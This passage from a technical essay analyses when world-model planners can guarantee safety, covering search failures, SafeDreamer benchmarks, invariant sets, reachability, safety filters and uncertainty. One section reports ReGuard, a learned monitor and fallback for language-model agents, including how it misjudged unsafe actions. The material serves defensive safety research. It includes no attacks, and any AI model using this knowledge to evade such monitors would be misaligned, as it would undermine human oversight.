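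Without scaling of this kind, a per-plan budget can become very loose. In *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) calculate that a limit of 1 on three-step plans would allow about 70 violations in a 200-step episode, because the budget resets with each new plan. Much smaller limits kept their agent safe, but it earned much less reward.

### How a search can miss

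Even when the constraint is hard, the search may stop at a plan that violates it. One cause is a *local minimum*, a plan whose total gets worse with every small change, even though a better plan exists further away.

Suppose a gripper on a rail must stop at least 30 centimetres from each of two glasses, which stand 20 centimetres apart along the rail. The planner's penalty is the sum of the squared shortfalls. If its first guess is the midpoint, the gripper is 10 centimetres from both glasses, so each shortfall is 20 and the penalty is 400 + 400 = 800. Moving the stopping point 5 centimetres towards one glass makes the shortfalls 25 and 15, which raises the penalty to 850. The penalty reaches 1,000 at the glass itself, then falls to zero on the far side. An optimiser that only accepts small moves that lower the penalty therefore stays at the midpoint and violates both limits. Giving the penalty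 a larger weight doesn't help, because it scales the penalty by the same factor at every stopping point.

Numerical solvers also allow small constraint violations. A solver with a tolerance of 0.001 accepts x = 1.001 as satisfying x ≤ 1. On the track, that error is a millimetre if the program measures distance in metres, but a metre if it uses kilometres. The usual remedy is to give the solver a slightly tighter limit than the real one.

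Time-outs are harder to deal with, because a solver that stops early may not have reached the allowed region. The barrier method stays within the limit from the start, so its latest answer is usable at any moment, whereas the augmented Lagrangian was still past the limit after three rounds.

The planners LeCun presents as results use a sampling search called the *cross-entropy method*. The program draws a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution, uses the world model to predict where each one leads, and keeps the best few. It then fits a new distribution to those and draws again. After several rounds, the samples cluster around good plans. The method doesn't need the slope of the cost function, so it can handle infinite costs, and a designer can enforce a constraint by discarding every sample that breaks it.

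However, the planner may return a plan that is not one of the tested samples. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) plans a robot arm's movements this way and returns the mean of the final distribution. The average of several safe plans can be unsafe. Suppose half of the kitchen robot's best plans go round the mat on the left and the other half on the right. Their average sideways movement is zero, which takes the robot straight over the mat.

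SafeDreamer, by Huang, Ji and colleagues, uses a constrained version of the method, which prefers samples whose predicted cost is under the limit. But the agent then draws a new action from the final distribution and carries it out. Suppose the surviving plans for the robot on the track stop at 0.95 metres on average, with a standard deviation of 3 centimetres. A new draw will land past the 1-metre mark about 5 per cent of the time, even if every plan in the last batch was safe.

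If a batch contains too few plans under the limit, their planner ranks all the plans by predicted cost and continues the search from those with the lowest. This is a sensible way to steer a search towards safer plans. But if the search never finds a plan under the limit, the agent acts anyway, so the planner is unsound by the definition used here, even with a perfect world model.

Restoring soundness takes little extra work. Before the robot moves, a separate program runs the chosen plan through the world model again, tests every predicted state and action against the constraint, and releases the plan only if it passes. The program that gated the lunar rover's language model in the previous section did this. The check has to cover the exact actions the robot will carry out, with a margin for rounding. Because the check doesn't depend on how the optimiser found those actions, engineers need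 to verify only the short checking program.

The extra computation is small as well. In one comparison, V-JEPA 2's planner tried 800 samples in each of 10 rounds, which took 16 seconds per action. A final check would add one prediction to those 8,000. If the plan fails the check, the robot needs a fallback, such as continuing with the last plan that passed or standing still. A check can therefore make premise 5 true, but it can't provide the feasible plan that premise 6 requires.

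### What the published planners minimise

The planning results in the Brown slides come from simpler systems than the one in the architecture diagrams, mainly V-JEPA 2, LeWorldModel and the DINO world model. The slides' diagram of the DINO world model shows a single cost, the distance to a target state.

V-JEPA 2 learns from video and then from about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. An operator shows the system a picture of the goal, such as a cup in a particular place. The planner minimises

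‖ẑ_T − z_g‖₁,

where ẑ_T is the predicted representation T steps ahead, z_g is the representation of the goal picture, and the bars mean the sum of the absolute differences between them. The stated objective has no term for harm along the way. As a demonstration of planning it worked fairly well. In two laboratories absent from its training data, the arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80 per cent of trials, and managed the same with a box in 65 per cent.

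The planner has one hard limit, which is that it samples only actions that move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres. Assran and colleagues imposed this limit to keep the predictions accurate, because larger movements were unusual in the training data. The averaging that can spoil a detour round an obstacle doesn't break this limit, because the mean of several short movements is also short. A rule such as "Do not hit the person reaching for the cup" is harder to enforce because the planner must predict what an action will do, and a picture of the goal cannot express the rule.

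*LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, describes a much smaller model that plans in under a second on simulated tasks such as pushing a block into position. Its planner also uses the cross-entropy method, minimising the squared distance ‖ẑ_H − z_g‖² between the final predicted representation and the goal, and its objective also has no guardrail term. *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) offers the same search and a related one, MPPI, which returns an average of its samples weighted towards those with lower objective values. It tests planning on a task that requires reaching a goal in a simulated pair of rooms.

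Neither V-JEPA 2 nor LeWorldModel tests whether a guardrail cost keeps this kind of planner from violating constraints. This is not a fair criticism of the papers, whose aim was to show that planning in a learned representation works at all.

Adding a penalty would also mean choosing its weight. LeWorldModel uses a squared distance, which gets steeper further from the goal, as (x − 2)² does on the track, so a penalty heavy enough for nearby goals could be too light for distant ones. V-JEPA 2's absolute distance has a constant slope in the representation, which should make a weight easier to choose. But how quickly the representation changes when the arm moves still depends on the network, and nobody has set a bound on that. A hard constraint with a final check avoids the need to choose a weight.

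### SafeDreamer and its successors

SafeDreamer comes closest to an experimental test of guardrail costs in a learned world model. Huang, Ji and colleagues cite LeCun's 2022 paper as an earlier design that combined a world model with costs. They built on DreamerV3, an agent that learns by trial and error inside its own world model and has no separate safety cost. SafeDreamer learns to predict safety costs as well as rewards. It has three variants. The first uses the constrained search described above, and the second adds an adjustable Lagrangian weight to that search. The third uses the world model only during training, to produce a policy that then acts without planning.

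The best-known results come from SafeDreamer. In a car-racing game with a cost of 1 for every step on which a wheel skids, it averaged a cost of 0.04 per episode, compared with 580 for DreamerV3, and earned almost the same reward. On a simulated Formula One track, SafeDreamer averaged 0.43 and DreamerV3 averaged 56, but SafeDreamer earned about a fifth less reward. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, each unit of cost is a step spent colliding or off the road. SafeDreamer reached its destination there on all ten test drives with an average cost of 2.2, compared with 14.1 for an agent trained with penalties in its reward.

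All of these figures come from the variant that doesn't plan while it acts. They are evidence that a world model helps to train a careful policy, but LeCun contrasts trained tendencies of this kind with his own approach. The averages are also above zero. An average cost of 0.04 means one skidding step in every 25 races.

Latyshev and colleagues retested SafeDreamer against their own system, SPOWL, on seven tasks in which simulated robots move around hazards. They also included TD-MPC2, a world-model planner with no safety limit. The table gives average reward and cost per episode after five million training steps.

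| Task | SafeDreamer reward | SafeDreamer cost | SPOWL reward | SPOWL cost | TD-MPC2 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, goal 1 | 12.0 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 1.5 | 52.3 |
| Point robot, goal 2 | 5.2 | 0 | 13.7 | 4.8 | 179.0 |
| Point robot, pushing | 12.5 | 7.3 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 34.2 |
| Point robot, buttons | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10.0 | 5.4 | 103.3 |
| Car, goal 1 | 6.6 | 0 | 31.3 | 1.0 | 51.2 |
| Four-legged "doggo", goal 1 | 1.1 | 0 | 19.0 | 0.3 | 72.6 |
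| Four-legged "ant", goal 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 38.9 | 2.0 | 70.9 |

SafeDreamer's zero-cost results mostly come with low rewards. An agent that hardly moves rarely hits anything. With the "ant", SafeDreamer could not start collecting data, because episodes may end before the 16 steps it needs. A competitor ran these tests, using numerical sensor readings, whereas SafeDreamer's main results used images. Results also varied widely between runs (10.3 ± 9.5 on the first task). The tests still suggest that "nearly zero cost" depends a good deal on the setting.

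SPOWL earns more reward, but its safety limit is relative to its trained policy. Its planner predicts the average reward and cost of following that policy, then looks for plans that are at least as good on both counts. If it finds none, it falls back on the policy's own plans. More than 60 per cent of its actions came from planning. This rule can make a decent policy safer, but if the policy is about to do something dangerous, a slightly less dangerous plan passes. Wang and colleagues still chose SafeDreamer as the representative defence for the evaluation-and-planning stage in their 2026 survey.

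The two teams' results differ on whether training a model to reconstruct its observations makes it safer, which matters for LeCun's architecture because a JEPA does no such reconstruction. When Huang, Ji and colleagues removed reconstruction from SafeDreamer's training, its costs on one task failed to fall, perhaps because the representation no longer kept the information the cost function needed. But Latyshev and colleagues found that adding reconstruction to SPOWL, which normally does without it, did not improve safety and lowered rewards. The question is still open because the tasks were so few and the systems so different.

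Huang, Ji and colleagues also ran a baseline that used the constrained search but predicted the results of each plan with the simulator itself instead of a learned model, so its world model was exact. It still struggled to stay safe where obstacles were dense or moving. They attribute this to the planner looking 15 steps ahead with no estimate of the costs beyond that. The search may also have contributed, since it drew only 150 plans per round.

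## Looking far enough ahead

The simulator-based planner in the SafeDreamer experiments had an exact world model and still wasn't safe. Even if the constraint is also correct, a planner that doesn't satisfy premise 6 can reach a state from which no feasible plan exists.

### A cart with a two-second horizon

A cart is travelling at 10 m/s, its top speed, towards a wall 30 metres away. It can brake at up to 2 m/s². Its planner has a two-second horizon, replans every second and picks the feasible plan that takes the cart furthest. The only constraint is that the cart must not go past the 30-metre mark. The world model is exact.

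The cart needs v²/(2 × 2) = v²/4 metres to stop from a speed of v m/s. At 10 m/s, it needs 25 metres and 5 seconds.

| Time | Distance to wall | Distance needed to stop | Next 2 s at full speed | Next 2 s at full braking | Feasible plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 25 m | 20 m | 16 m | yes |
| 1 s | 20 m | 25 m | 20 m | 16 m | yes |
| 2 s | 10 m | 25 m | 20 m | 16 m | no |

At 0 seconds the planner chooses full speed, which would leave the cart 10 metres short of the wall when the horizon ends. At 1 second it chooses full speed again, because that would take the cart exactly to the 30-metre mark by the end of the horizon. At 2 seconds every plan breaks the constraint. Even if the cart brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall about 1.1 seconds later at √(10² − 2 × 2 × 10), or 7.7 m/s. Moving the wall half a metre further away would only reduce the impact to 7.6 m/s, so the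 crash doesn't depend on the exact fit at 1 second.

The planner's choice at 0 seconds made the crash unavoidable. The cart had 5 metres to spare at that point, but after one second at full speed it was 5 metres short. The plan at 1 second was still feasible because a feasible plan only has to avoid violations up to its horizon.

A longer horizon would keep the cart from hitting the wall. With a six-second horizon, five seconds of the approved plan remain after the cart carries out the first second, which is enough time to stop from any speed it can reach. A five-second horizon might not be enough, because the planner could approve a plan in which the cart is still rolling at 1.1 m/s when it reaches the wall. The horizon has to cover the stopping time plus one replanning step. For a loaded oil tanker, that would be many minutes. Grüne gives a more general condition, which is that beyond some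 horizon, looking further ahead must not rule out any more starting states. He adds that this is difficult to verify.

### Ending every plan somewhere safe

The designer could instead keep the two-second horizon and require each plan to end in a state from which the cart can still stop before the wall. This means v²/4 ≤ d, where d is the distance to the wall. The planner now has to reject full speed at 0 seconds, because that plan ends 10 metres from the wall and the cart would need 25 metres to stop. The best plan that meets the condition brakes at 0.95 m/s² for one second and at 2 m/s² for the next. After the first second, the cart is doing 9.05 m/s with 20.5 metres left, exactly the distance it needs to stop. It then has to brake fully, and it comes to rest at the wall about 5.5 seconds after the start. A real cart would also need a margin for errors in the model.

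Engineers call this condition a *terminal constraint*, and the states that meet it the *terminal set*. It works because the states from which the cart can stop form an *invariant set*, meaning that from any state in the set, some choice of actions keeps the system inside it for ever. Full braking keeps the cart in this set because each metre it travels shortens both its distance to the wall and its stopping distance by a metre, so a cart that starts with enough room to stop continues to have enough.

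*Model Predictive Control* (Rawlings, Mayne and Diehl, 2017), the standard textbook on the method, defines the property formally. A set K is control invariant if for every state s in K there is an allowed action a such that f(s, a) is also in K. If K also lies inside the allowed set C, and every plan must end in K, the planner has *recursive feasibility*, which means that if a feasible plan exists now, one will exist at every later replanning step. The proof builds the next plan from the current one.

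- Suppose the current plan is a₀, a₁, …, a_H₋₁, with predicted states s₁, …, s_H. All of these lie in C, and s_H lies in K.
- The system carries out a₀. The model is exact, so the system arrives at s₁.
- K is invariant, so some allowed action b leads from s_H to another state in K.
- The plan a₁, …, a_H₋₁, b is therefore feasible from s₁. It passes through s₂, …, s_H, which were already in C, and it ends in K.

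The same argument applies at every later step. Grüne credits the framework engineers now use for such proofs to *Constrained model predictive control*, a 2000 survey by Mayne and three co-authors.

The system can get the shifted plan without searching, by storing the old plan and appending b. If the optimiser runs out of time, the system can carry out the stored plan. However, the second step of the proof assumes the model is exact, and Rawlings and colleagues warn that disturbances, model error and errors in the estimated state can all destroy recursive feasibility.

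A planner that never violates its constraints always stays inside an invariant set, even if nobody has identified that set. *Robust constraint satisfaction* (Kerrigan, 2000) states that a system can satisfy its constraints for all time if and only if it starts inside an invariant set. The "only if" half holds because, if a system runs forever without a violation, the states it passes through form an invariant set, since from each of them some action led to another.

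The simplest terminal set is a single state of rest, which is invariant because the system can stay there. But if the cart's two-second plans must all end at rest, the planner has no feasible plan from any speed above 4 m/s, even on an empty road. *Receding-Constraint Model Predictive Control using a Learned Approximate Control-Invariant Set* (2023) notes that this choice can drastically reduce the states from which a controller works. The tutorial *Implementation of Linear Model Predictive Control* (2021) describes the opposite extreme, where the terminal set is the largest invariant set and the controller works from every state in it, whatever the horizon. With "able to stop" as the terminal constraint, the cart could look only one second ahead and still stay safe from every state where staying safe is possible. Designers can therefore trade a long horizon, which requires more computation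 at every step, for a large terminal set, which requires more analysis beforehand.

LeCun's formula adds up guardrail costs from step 1 to step H and contains no safety condition on what happens afterwards. The critic in his 2022 design, which learns to estimate future cost, could account for those later steps. To support a guarantee, though, it would have to identify every state from which a violation can no longer be avoided.

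### Finding a safe set

In a small, finite world, a program can find the largest invariant set by elimination. Take the corridor with a pit in cell 0, in the version where the robot has to keep moving and a gate locks behind it when it enters cell 1. The program starts with the allowed cells, 1 to 5. The only move from cell 1 leads into the pit, so the program removes cell 1. The robot can move from each remaining cell to another remaining cell, so the elimination ends with cells 2 to 5. If the constraint forbids cell 1 as well as the pit, even a planner that looks only one move ahead is safe.

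*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* extends this idea to continuous states and also measures how much room is left. Let ℓ(s) be the distance to failure in state s, with negative values for states that have already failed. The *safety value* of a state is

V(s) = max over policies of (min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ)),

the closest the system comes to failure if it does its best to stay away. The largest safe set contains the states where V(s) ≥ 0. For the cart, V is d − v²/4, which is 5 metres at the start and −5 metres one second later.

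Most systems have no such formula, so a program starts with V = ℓ and repeatedly replaces V(s) with the smaller of ℓ(s) and the largest V(f(s, a)) over all actions a. Each round adds one step of lookahead. As the time step shrinks towards zero, this rule becomes the differential equation that gives the method its name.

The drawback is the size of the table. With 100 grid points per dimension, the cart's position and speed need 10⁴ cells. An object moving through space has three position and three velocity coordinates, so it needs 10¹² cells. At four bytes per cell, that is 4 terabytes, and the program has to go through the whole table in every round. Adding orientation and spin brings the number of dimensions to twelve and the number of cells to 10²⁴. Rawlings and colleagues say that engineers can rarely use dynamic programming, the general technique behind this calculation, on non-linear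 or constrained problems unless the state has few dimensions.

Designers can use a smaller invariant set that is easier to describe, and lose only some performance. An approximation that is too large in places is more dangerous, because it contains states from which the system can't stay inside it. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* (2025) acknowledges that using such an approximate set as the terminal set does not ensure recursive feasibility.

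A *control barrier function* avoids the table by having the designer propose a formula. Despite its name, it restricts the choice of action directly, unlike the logarithmic barrier, which adds a term to the cost. The designer chooses a function h that is zero or more only in allowed states, and a number α between 0 and 1. The controller may then take only actions that satisfy

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(sₜ).

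If h starts at 5 and α is 0.5, h must be at least 2.5 after one step and 1.25 after two, so it never becomes negative. With h = d − v²/4, the cart must brake at 1.46 m/s² or more in its first second. The controller looks only one step ahead, so the check takes little compute.

h is hard to choose because every state with h ≥ 0 needs at least one action that satisfies the condition. A natural choice, the distance to the wall (h = d), does not meet this requirement. At full speed, the distance falls from 30 to 20 metres and then to 10, and both steps satisfy the condition. At 2 seconds, the condition requires the cart to have at least 5 metres left after the next step, but even full braking leaves only 1.

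A *safety filter* lets designers use a safe set with any decision-maker, including one they don't trust. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) describes its parts as a monitor that checks each proposed action, a fallback policy that can take over, and a rule for switching between them. In a *predictive safety filter*, the monitor is a planner. It looks for a plan that begins with the proposed action and ends in a known safe set. If there is none, it changes the action just enough to make such a plan possible. If a human driver orders full speed at 0 seconds, the filter calculates that the cart could no longer stop and applies 0.95 m/s² of braking.

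*Shielding* is closely related. In a finite model, a program works out the safe actions for every state in advance and blocks the rest at run time. *Model predictive shielding* simulates the fallback policy taking over right after the proposed action, and allows the action only if the system stays safe in the simulation. Wang and colleagues chose shielding as the representative defence for the stage where a system carries out its decisions. Each of these filters relies on its own model, so premise 1 must hold for them as much as for the planner.

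### Between the steps

The theorem covers only the states at time steps. Suppose the cart must not enter a walkway between the 13-metre and 17-metre marks. The planner predicts that at full speed the cart will be at 10 metres after one second and at 20 metres after two. Both positions are allowed, so the planner approves a plan that drives the cart through the walkway, even though the world model's predictions are correct.

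A designer can fix this by checking more often and widening the forbidden zone. If the program checks the cart's position every 0.1 seconds, the cart moves at most 1 metre between checks, so it is never more than half a metre from a checked position. Adding half a metre to each side of the walkway is then enough. The designer can also do the mathematics in continuous time instead. The controller in *Safe-by-Design* (2025) works this way, and its safety proof covers every moment after the start.

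The time between decisions also affects which sets are invariant. A robot that has to keep moving in a corridor with two safe cells and a pit at each end can survive by alternating left and right. If it has to repeat each command for two moves, it falls. *Safe Adaptive-Sampling Control via Robust M-Step Hold Model Predictive Control* (2026) studies controllers that hold each action for M steps before replanning, so it requires a terminal set that is invariant under held actions. With such a set, it proves that a feasible plan exists at every replanning time and that the constraints hold at every step in between.

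### When no plan is feasible

At 2 seconds the cart's planner has nothing to output, but the cart is still moving. If the motor keeps to its last command, the cart hits the wall at 10 m/s. Following the last approved plan is no better, because that plan was to drive at full speed all the way to the wall. That fallback works only if every plan ends in a safe set. Full braking reduces the impact speed to 7.7 m/s and the collision energy by 40 per cent. The designer should therefore decide in advance what the system does when its search fails.

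Some designers relax the terminal constraint instead. They allow the plan to miss the terminal set but heavily penalise the size of the miss. *Parallel-Constraint Model Predictive Control* describes this as a way to recover feasibility temporarily, in the hope that the system can satisfy the constraint again later. Kerrigan also covers relaxing the constraints themselves. He presents one method for designing controllers that satisfy every constraint whenever possible, and another that minimises the number of violations in a list ranked by priority. With such a list, a cart that can't avoid both a person and a stack of boxes would hit the boxes. Ranking harms this way is sensible, but the guarantee no longer applies.

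Stopping is a safe fallback only if the system can stop without a violation on the way and the stopped state belongs to an invariant set. The cart meets both conditions if it brakes early enough, because it can stop before the wall and will then stay clear of it forever. But a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps going, and a drone that stops its motors falls.

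Pandya and colleagues make the same criticism of guardrails for language models, which usually respond to danger by blocking the model's output. If a language model is steering a car towards an obstacle at high speed, blocking its next steering command causes the accident.

### Safe sets for language-model agents

Pandya and colleagues therefore tried to define and learn a safe set for agents that read and write text. Such an agent never sees the state of the world directly. It has an internal representation z of what it has read and done so far, and a decoder D maps z to a state. If F is the set of failures, the safe set contains every z from which some policy keeps D(z) out of F forever. This is the invariant set of control theory, except that it depends on the representation. Pandya and colleagues note that when one z could stand for several states, a robust version would require all of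 them to be outside F.

A grid is impractical in their driving test because each observation becomes an array of 370 × 1,024 numbers. They used trial and error in a simulator to train a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate the safety value. They call the result ReGuard and use it as both monitor and fallback policy.

In the driving test, a car moves at constant speed along a road with two round obstacles. It can steer but not brake. The guardrail reads a text description of the car's position and surroundings and chooses left, right or straight on. Each system in the table steered the car on its own.

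| System | Reached the goal safely | Crashed or left the road |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal thinking | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard's results were fairly close to those of the filter with access to the true state. The comparison with GPT-5 and GPT-4o is less informative, since neither had any training on the task.

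ReGuard's mistakes as a monitor are more worrying than its overall score suggests. It approved 99 per cent of the actions after which its fallback policy kept the car safe, but flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which the fallback failed. It overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, so its learned safe set was too large.

Pandya and colleagues also used the same ReGuard model, without retraining, to guard three language models that were driving. They compared it with LlamaGuard, a classifier that labels outputs safe or unsafe, which they had retrained to predict whether the next action would cause a failure. LlamaGuard could only stop the car when it predicted a failure. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the car ended the simulation, and no more cars reached the goal than without a guardrail. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

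They then gave LlamaGuard a fallback policy that had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs when it steered alone, but the success rate still hardly improved. LlamaGuard looked only one action ahead, so it often detected the danger too late for the car to avoid the obstacle.

The other tests were less demanding. In a simulated online shop, the guardrail had to bring a basket under a $50 budget before checkout, with time to remove only five items. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded from seven of eight starting baskets, and the untrained Llama model succeeded from five. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated human driver only when it judged the driver's intended action unsafe. This raised the success rate from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. But the researchers gave ReGuard the correct steering action each time, so the test mainly measured whether its advice was persuasive.

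Pandya and colleagues say they offer no formal guarantee, though they point to statistical methods that could check a learned controller afterwards. Their training method also needs a simulator that reliably identifies which actions end in harm, and no such simulator exists for many of the tasks people want to give to agents.

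## What it would take for a world model to be exact

Premise 1 is that f(s, a) = r(s, a) for every state and action the planner may consider. The meaning was clear in the corridor and cart examples because each action had one result, the system could read the whole state, and the model described all of it. Few real settings have all three features, and "exact" means something different when one of them is missing.

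Even with all three, a planner that knows the right rule may be unable to compute its consequences exactly. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, notes that an agent might know the true physics and the starting conditions and still be able to infer the consequences only roughly. LeCun told Manyika that quantum field theory could describe their conversation, but only by measuring the wave function of a space containing both men and then running an "insanely large" computation. The f in the theorem must therefore be the function the computer evaluates in the time available, including any rounding.

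### When the world involves chance

Suppose that cell 1 of the corridor is icy again, but a robot stepping left into it slides on into the pit only one time in ten. The next state is then random, so an exact model can only give the true probabilities, which are 90 per cent for cell 1 and 10 per cent for the pit.

The planner can now calculate the exact risk of every plan. LRR and RLL each have a 10 per cent chance of a fall, and LRL, which steps onto the ice twice, has a 19 per cent chance. But the planner can't predict whether the robot will slide on a particular run. To make a fall impossible, it has to reject every plan with any chance of one, which leaves only RLR, RRL and RRR.

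This works only if some plan has no unsafe outcome. Suppose the robot on the track, which must not pass the 1-metre mark, has a Gaussian stopping error with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. A Gaussian gives some probability to errors of every size, so the robot always has some chance of passing the mark. That chance is about 10⁻⁹ if it aims 6 centimetres short and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁸ if it aims 30 centimetres short. A planner that requires the chance to be zero therefore has no feasible plan.

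Engineers usually respond with a *chance constraint*, which allows a violation with at most a stated probability ε:

P(some state along the plan lies outside C) ≤ ε.

A limit on the probability of a violation differs from the budget in a constrained Markov decision process, which limits the average amount of violation. If the warehouse robot enters the walkway on one shift in a hundred, it meets a 1 per cent limit on the probability of a violation per shift, whether it stays there for 2 seconds or 200.

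Small risks add up. Suppose the robot makes one stop every second, always aiming 6 centimetres short, and the errors are independent. A year has about 31.5 million seconds, so the chance of at least one overshoot in a year is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^31,500,000 ≈ 3.1 per cent.

For a fleet of 100 such robots, the yearly risk is about 96 per cent. Because risk accumulates over millions of plans, the designer would have to set ε at about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per second to keep one robot's yearly risk to one in a million.

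If the error really is Gaussian, aiming 7 centimetres short instead of 6 cuts the yearly risk from 3 per cent to about 0.004 per cent. However, that figure depends on the frequency of errors so rare that nobody has seen them. At one stop per second, a test would take about 25,000 years on average to produce a single overshoot of 7 centimetres. A worn brake or a patch of oil could make such errors far more common than the formula implies.

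The Gaussian formula can also overstate the risk. It gives errors of every size a nonzero probability, even an impossible one-kilometre overshoot on a short track, so no plan can satisfy the hard constraint. If engineers can show that the error never exceeds 5 centimetres, an exact model would give larger errors a probability of zero, and the robot could satisfy the constraint by aiming 5 centimetres short.

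Chance constraints are awkward in LeCun's design because his models don't produce probabilities. In his Brown slides, LeCun advises researchers to abandon probabilistic models in favour of energy-based ones, because nobody knows how to compute a probability distribution over all possible video frames. An energy is a score that is low for outcomes that fit the data and higher for the rest. It doesn't measure how likely an outcome is, so a designer who wanted to limit the risk to 10⁻⁹ would first need a reliable way to convert energies into probabilities.

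### When the system can't see the whole state

Exact dynamics are little help to a system that doesn't know its starting state, like the corridor robot that mistook cell 1 for cell 2. To handle this uncertainty, the planner starts with the set B₀ of all states that fit the observations. For each action in a plan, it applies the model to every state in the current set to get the set of states the system could be in next. It approves the plan only if every state in all of these sets is allowed. After acting, the system removes any states that contradict its new observations.

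Suppose the robot knows only that it is in cell 1 or cell 2. A switch in its bumper closes when it reaches the end wall in cell 5. The plan RRR takes the set {1, 2} to {2, 3}, then {3, 4}, then {4, 5}, and all of these cells are safe. If the switch closes at the end, the robot is in cell 5, and if not, it is in cell 4. Either way, it learns its position without risking entry into an unsafe cell.

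Sometimes there is no such plan. If cells 0 and 5 are both pits and the robot knows only that it is in cell 1 or cell 4, a step in either direction might be fatal. Unless the robot can stand still or observe more, no plan is feasible. A designer could then assign a probability to each possible state and use a chance constraint, but could no longer claim that a violation is impossible.

The hidden part of the state is often a physical property instead of a position. In *Physically Viable World Models*, Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026) built simulated scenes that look almost the same but behave differently. In one, a robot arm pushes a freestanding wall along a fixed path. Whether the wall slides or topples depends on the friction of the floor and how high the arm touches the wall. In another, a robot pours a liquid that may flow like water or like honey, and how long the robot should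 hold the glass tilted depends on which it is.

Thorpe and colleagues tested vision-language models, video generators and models that predict the results of actions in a learned representation. The models often gave plausible answers that were inconsistent with the physics, and some of their plans were impossible to carry out. Thorpe and colleagues blame the training objective, not any one architecture. Several physical systems can produce the same observations, so training a model to predict observations doesn't teach it which system produced them, and more video of the same kind may not help. Experiments designed to reveal the missing property can identify the right system, as can full access to the state or strong prior knowledge of the physics.

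For a planner, this means treating friction as part of the state. If the floor might be slippery or rough, the planner should approve a push only if the wall stays up in both cases. Thorpe and colleagues also suggest gathering more information first. A nudge might reveal the friction, provided it is safe on either floor.

### When the model leaves things out

LeCun's world model predicts representations of states rather than full states. An encoder uses the system's observations to turn each state s into a representation z = E(s), and the model predicts the next representation. The guardrails receive only these representations, so they can't account for anything the encoder leaves out, even if every prediction is right.

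If a safe state s and an unsafe state s′ have the same representation, E(s) = E(s′), then no constraint on the representation can allow s and reject s′.

**Proof.** A constraint on the representation is a function g that returns "allowed" or "rejected" for each z. Since E(s) = E(s′), it follows that g(E(s)) = g(E(s′)), so the constraint returns the same value for both states.

The same argument applies to a guardrail cost, so neither a heavier penalty nor a better optimiser can help. Suppose a kitchen robot's representation records where a cup is but not how hot its contents are. A rule against carrying scalding water over a child must then either forbid carrying any cup over a child or allow the robot to carry boiling water there. Only the first option preserves the guarantee. In general, the designer has to reject every representation that might stand for an unsafe state, even if it usually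 stands for a safe one.

A model can predict accurately even if its encoder gives some safe and unsafe states the same representation. In the extreme case, the encoder gives every state the same representation, so the model predicts the next representation perfectly, but no guardrail can distinguish safe states from unsafe ones. LeCun calls this *collapse* and recommends training methods that prevent it, some by making the representation carry as much information as possible. But a representation can be far from collapsed and still merge a few safe states with unsafe ones.

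LeCun says in his Brown slides that a world model should leave out detail and be neither a simulator nor a digital twin. He gives the good example of the ideal gas law, which predicts the pressure of a gas from its volume, temperature and quantity, and ignores the position and velocity of every molecule. If the rule is that a boiler's pressure must stay below a limit, those are the right details to ignore, because states that share a representation also share a pressure and so are either all safe or all unsafe.

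LeCun would drop a detail because the model can't predict it, but an unpredictable detail may still matter for safety. He tells Manyika that animate objects are much harder to predict than inanimate ones, and most guardrails are meant to protect people and animals. A JEPA won't necessarily lose track of a child, since its training also favours keeping information about the scene. But nothing in that training ensures that it will keep the details a particular rule needs.

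Thorpe and colleagues agree with LeCun that a model should leave things out, but they differ on what to omit. They want the simplest model that keeps every distinction relevant to the question at hand. If the question is whether an action is safe, the relevant distinctions depend on the guardrails. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) lists some that a learned model may omit, including friction, force, motor limits, communication delay and worn hardware.

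If the developers of a general-purpose system train the encoder before they write the guardrails, a new guardrail may depend on information the encoder discards. They would then have to retrain the encoder or give the guardrail its own source of information, such as a thermometer for the cup.

Planning at several levels makes the problem worse, because the higher levels discard more detail. In LeCun's example of a trip to Paris, the top-level model might represent "take a taxi to the airport" without representing the roads, so a guardrail at that level can't rule out a flooded road. A lower level may detect the flood, but by then its subgoal may already be impossible to reach safely.

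### Why the model need not be exact

The theorem assumes a more accurate model than safety requires. An *over-approximation* is a model that predicts, for every state s and action a, a set F(s, a) of possible next states that contains the real one, r(s, a). The planner starts from a set B₀ that contains the real starting state, and forms each later set Bₜ₊₁ as the union of F(s, aₜ) over all s in Bₜ. It approves a plan only if all of these sets lie inside C.

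The proof is the same induction as before. The real state is in B₀. If it is in Bₜ, the real next state is in F(sₜ, aₜ), and so in Bₜ₊₁. The real state is therefore always in the predicted set, and every state in that set is allowed.

An over-approximation deals with all the difficulties so far. If the world involves chance, F contains every possible outcome. If part of the state is hidden, B₀ contains every state that fits the observations. If the model uses representations, each z stands for all the states that share it. The designer doesn't need the right probabilities or a single correct prediction in any of these cases.

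Planning for the worst case makes the planner more cautious. The cart from the previous section was travelling at 10 m/s, 30 metres from a wall, and its brakes could deliver 2 m/s², so it needed 25 metres to stop. Suppose the designer knows only that the brakes deliver at least 1.6 m/s². In the worst case the cart needs 31.25 metres, so the planner finds no feasible plan, even though the real cart has 5 metres to spare. The planner has a feasible plan at 30 metres only if the cart has slowed to just under 9.8 m/s, or to about 7.7 m/s if the designer can guarantee only 1 m/s².

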